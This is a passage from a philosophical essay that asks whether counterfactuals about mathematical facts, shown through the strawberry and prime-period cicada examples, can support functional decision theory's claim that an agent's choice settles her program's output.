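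Both of these contrasts are sharper for mathematics. The atoms and the molecule exist at the same time, but the product of 678 and 987 isn't located in time. Nor can one proof of a theorem preempt another by making the theorem true first. Wilson could answer that these are differences between kinds of causation, like those between a collision and a famine. Whether "causation" is the right word then depends on how broad a category is useful.

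Whether the dependence is called causal matters less to a sensible agent. If Socrates cares whether Xanthippe becomes a widow, he should consider that before drinking the hemlock, whether his death causes her widowhood or grounds it. A decision theory that ignored everything an act brings about non-causally would be bad. Arif Ahmed objects that a theory that uses non-causal counterfactual dependence doesn't deserve to be called causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that many supporters of causal decision theory don't share the view of causation behind Ahmed's objection. Drescher is therefore right that an agent can reasonably act for the sake of something she doesn't cause. But Xanthippe's widowhood depends on Socrates' act, and it remains to be shown that a program's output depends on an agent's act in the same way.

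### Strawberries and cicadas

Mathematical facts can also explain physical ones. In an example from Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Lange thinks this explains her failure by showing that it was more inevitable than any law of nature could make it. We don't have to trace what caused her to put each strawberry where she did.

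Carl Craver and Mark Povich pointed out that the arithmetic also works in reverse. If a mother of three shares her strawberries equally, it follows just as necessarily that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain why she didn't. Lange replied that the numbers of children and strawberries, unlike her success, help define the task she faces. The distinction is reasonable, but it gets the direction of explanation from the task rather than the arithmetic.

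Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley tried to capture such explanations with counterfactuals. Their 2017 example, which Alan Baker had made well known, concerns North American cicadas that emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. One hypothesis is that prime-numbered periods protect them from predators with shorter cycles. The table shows how many years pass after a predator and a cicada emerge together before they do so again.

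| Predator's cycle | 12-year cicada | 13-year cicada | 14-year cicada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 years | 12 | 39 | 42 |
| 4 years | 12 | 52 | 28 |
| 6 years | 12 | 78 | 42 |

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley argue that the life cycle of 13-year cicadas depends counterfactually on 13 being prime. They suppose that 13 also has the factors 2 and 6, and keep as much of the rest of mathematics as they can without contradiction. They hold fixed how the numbers correspond to the cicadas' years, then work out what would change in nature. A predator with a two-year cycle would meet the cicadas every time they emerged, so natural selection wouldn't have favoured a 13-year period.

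Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2021 that these explanations don't simply parallel ordinary counterfactual ones and face problems that the ordinary ones avoid. The cicadas show how hard it is to contain a change in arithmetic. A predator that waits two years six times arrives after 12 years because the waits add up to 12. If we make 2 × 6 equal 13 but leave addition alone, the predator still arrives a year early and the cicadas are still safe. To put them in danger, we have to change addition as well. We then have to decide where in the sequence the extra year appears, which affects when other animals emerge.

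A defender can answer that these details don't matter, because any alteration that made the predator's cycle fit evenly into 13 years would take away the cicadas' advantage. The conclusion would then hold on every version worth considering. This answer is better than choosing one version by intuition, but it depends on knowing which versions are worth considering, and Kocurek's account of counterpossibles doesn't explain how to know that.

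### From the arithmetic to the choice

This method gives followers of FDT something useful. Suppose the twins' program in fact returns "cooperate", and we change this one mathematical fact so that it returns "defect". If we hold fixed that both machines run the program correctly, both now defect. The impossible world in which only one machine changes drops out, because it breaks the correspondence between the program and the machines. So there is a principled reason to accept this conditional:

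If the program returned "defect", both twins would defect.

But an agent deciding what to do needs to know what would happen if she defected. To get from that to her twin's behaviour, she needs another conditional as well:

If she defected, the program would return "defect".

The accounts of mathematical explanation don't support this second step. They describe how physical facts depend on mathematical ones, but she needs the mathematical fact to depend on what she does. The mother of three can buy a 24th strawberry, but she can't make 23 divisible by three.

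A follower of FDT will say that this misdescribes the agent. Her deliberation is the running of the program, so she isn't trying to alter it from outside with a physical act. When she reaches a decision, she settles what the program returns. But someone who multiplies 678 by 987 also runs a procedure to its end, and nobody thinks she makes the product equal 669186. The difference seems to be that a decision reflects what the agent wants. But if she had wanted something else, either the program would have received a different input or she would have been running a different program. In neither case does the same function return a different output for the same input.

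Drescher has less to prove because he never claimed that the agent acts on the mathematics. He needs only the link between her choice and her twin's, which would still hold if she cooperated for the sake of her twin's cooperation. His later example in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* shows why this link may not be enough. In that example, an agent who takes both boxes can infer that a distant digit of π is 0. The inference is valid whatever her reason for taking them, but she has no choice about what the digit is.

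Grounding would help to exclude that case, since the contents of the box depend on the digit and not the reverse. But her own program's output is also a mathematical fact, and like the digit, it doesn't depend on a physical act. She could be justified in holding π fixed while letting her program's output vary only because she is the one computing that output, and the theory of grounding doesn't explain why computing a fact should give anyone a choice about it.
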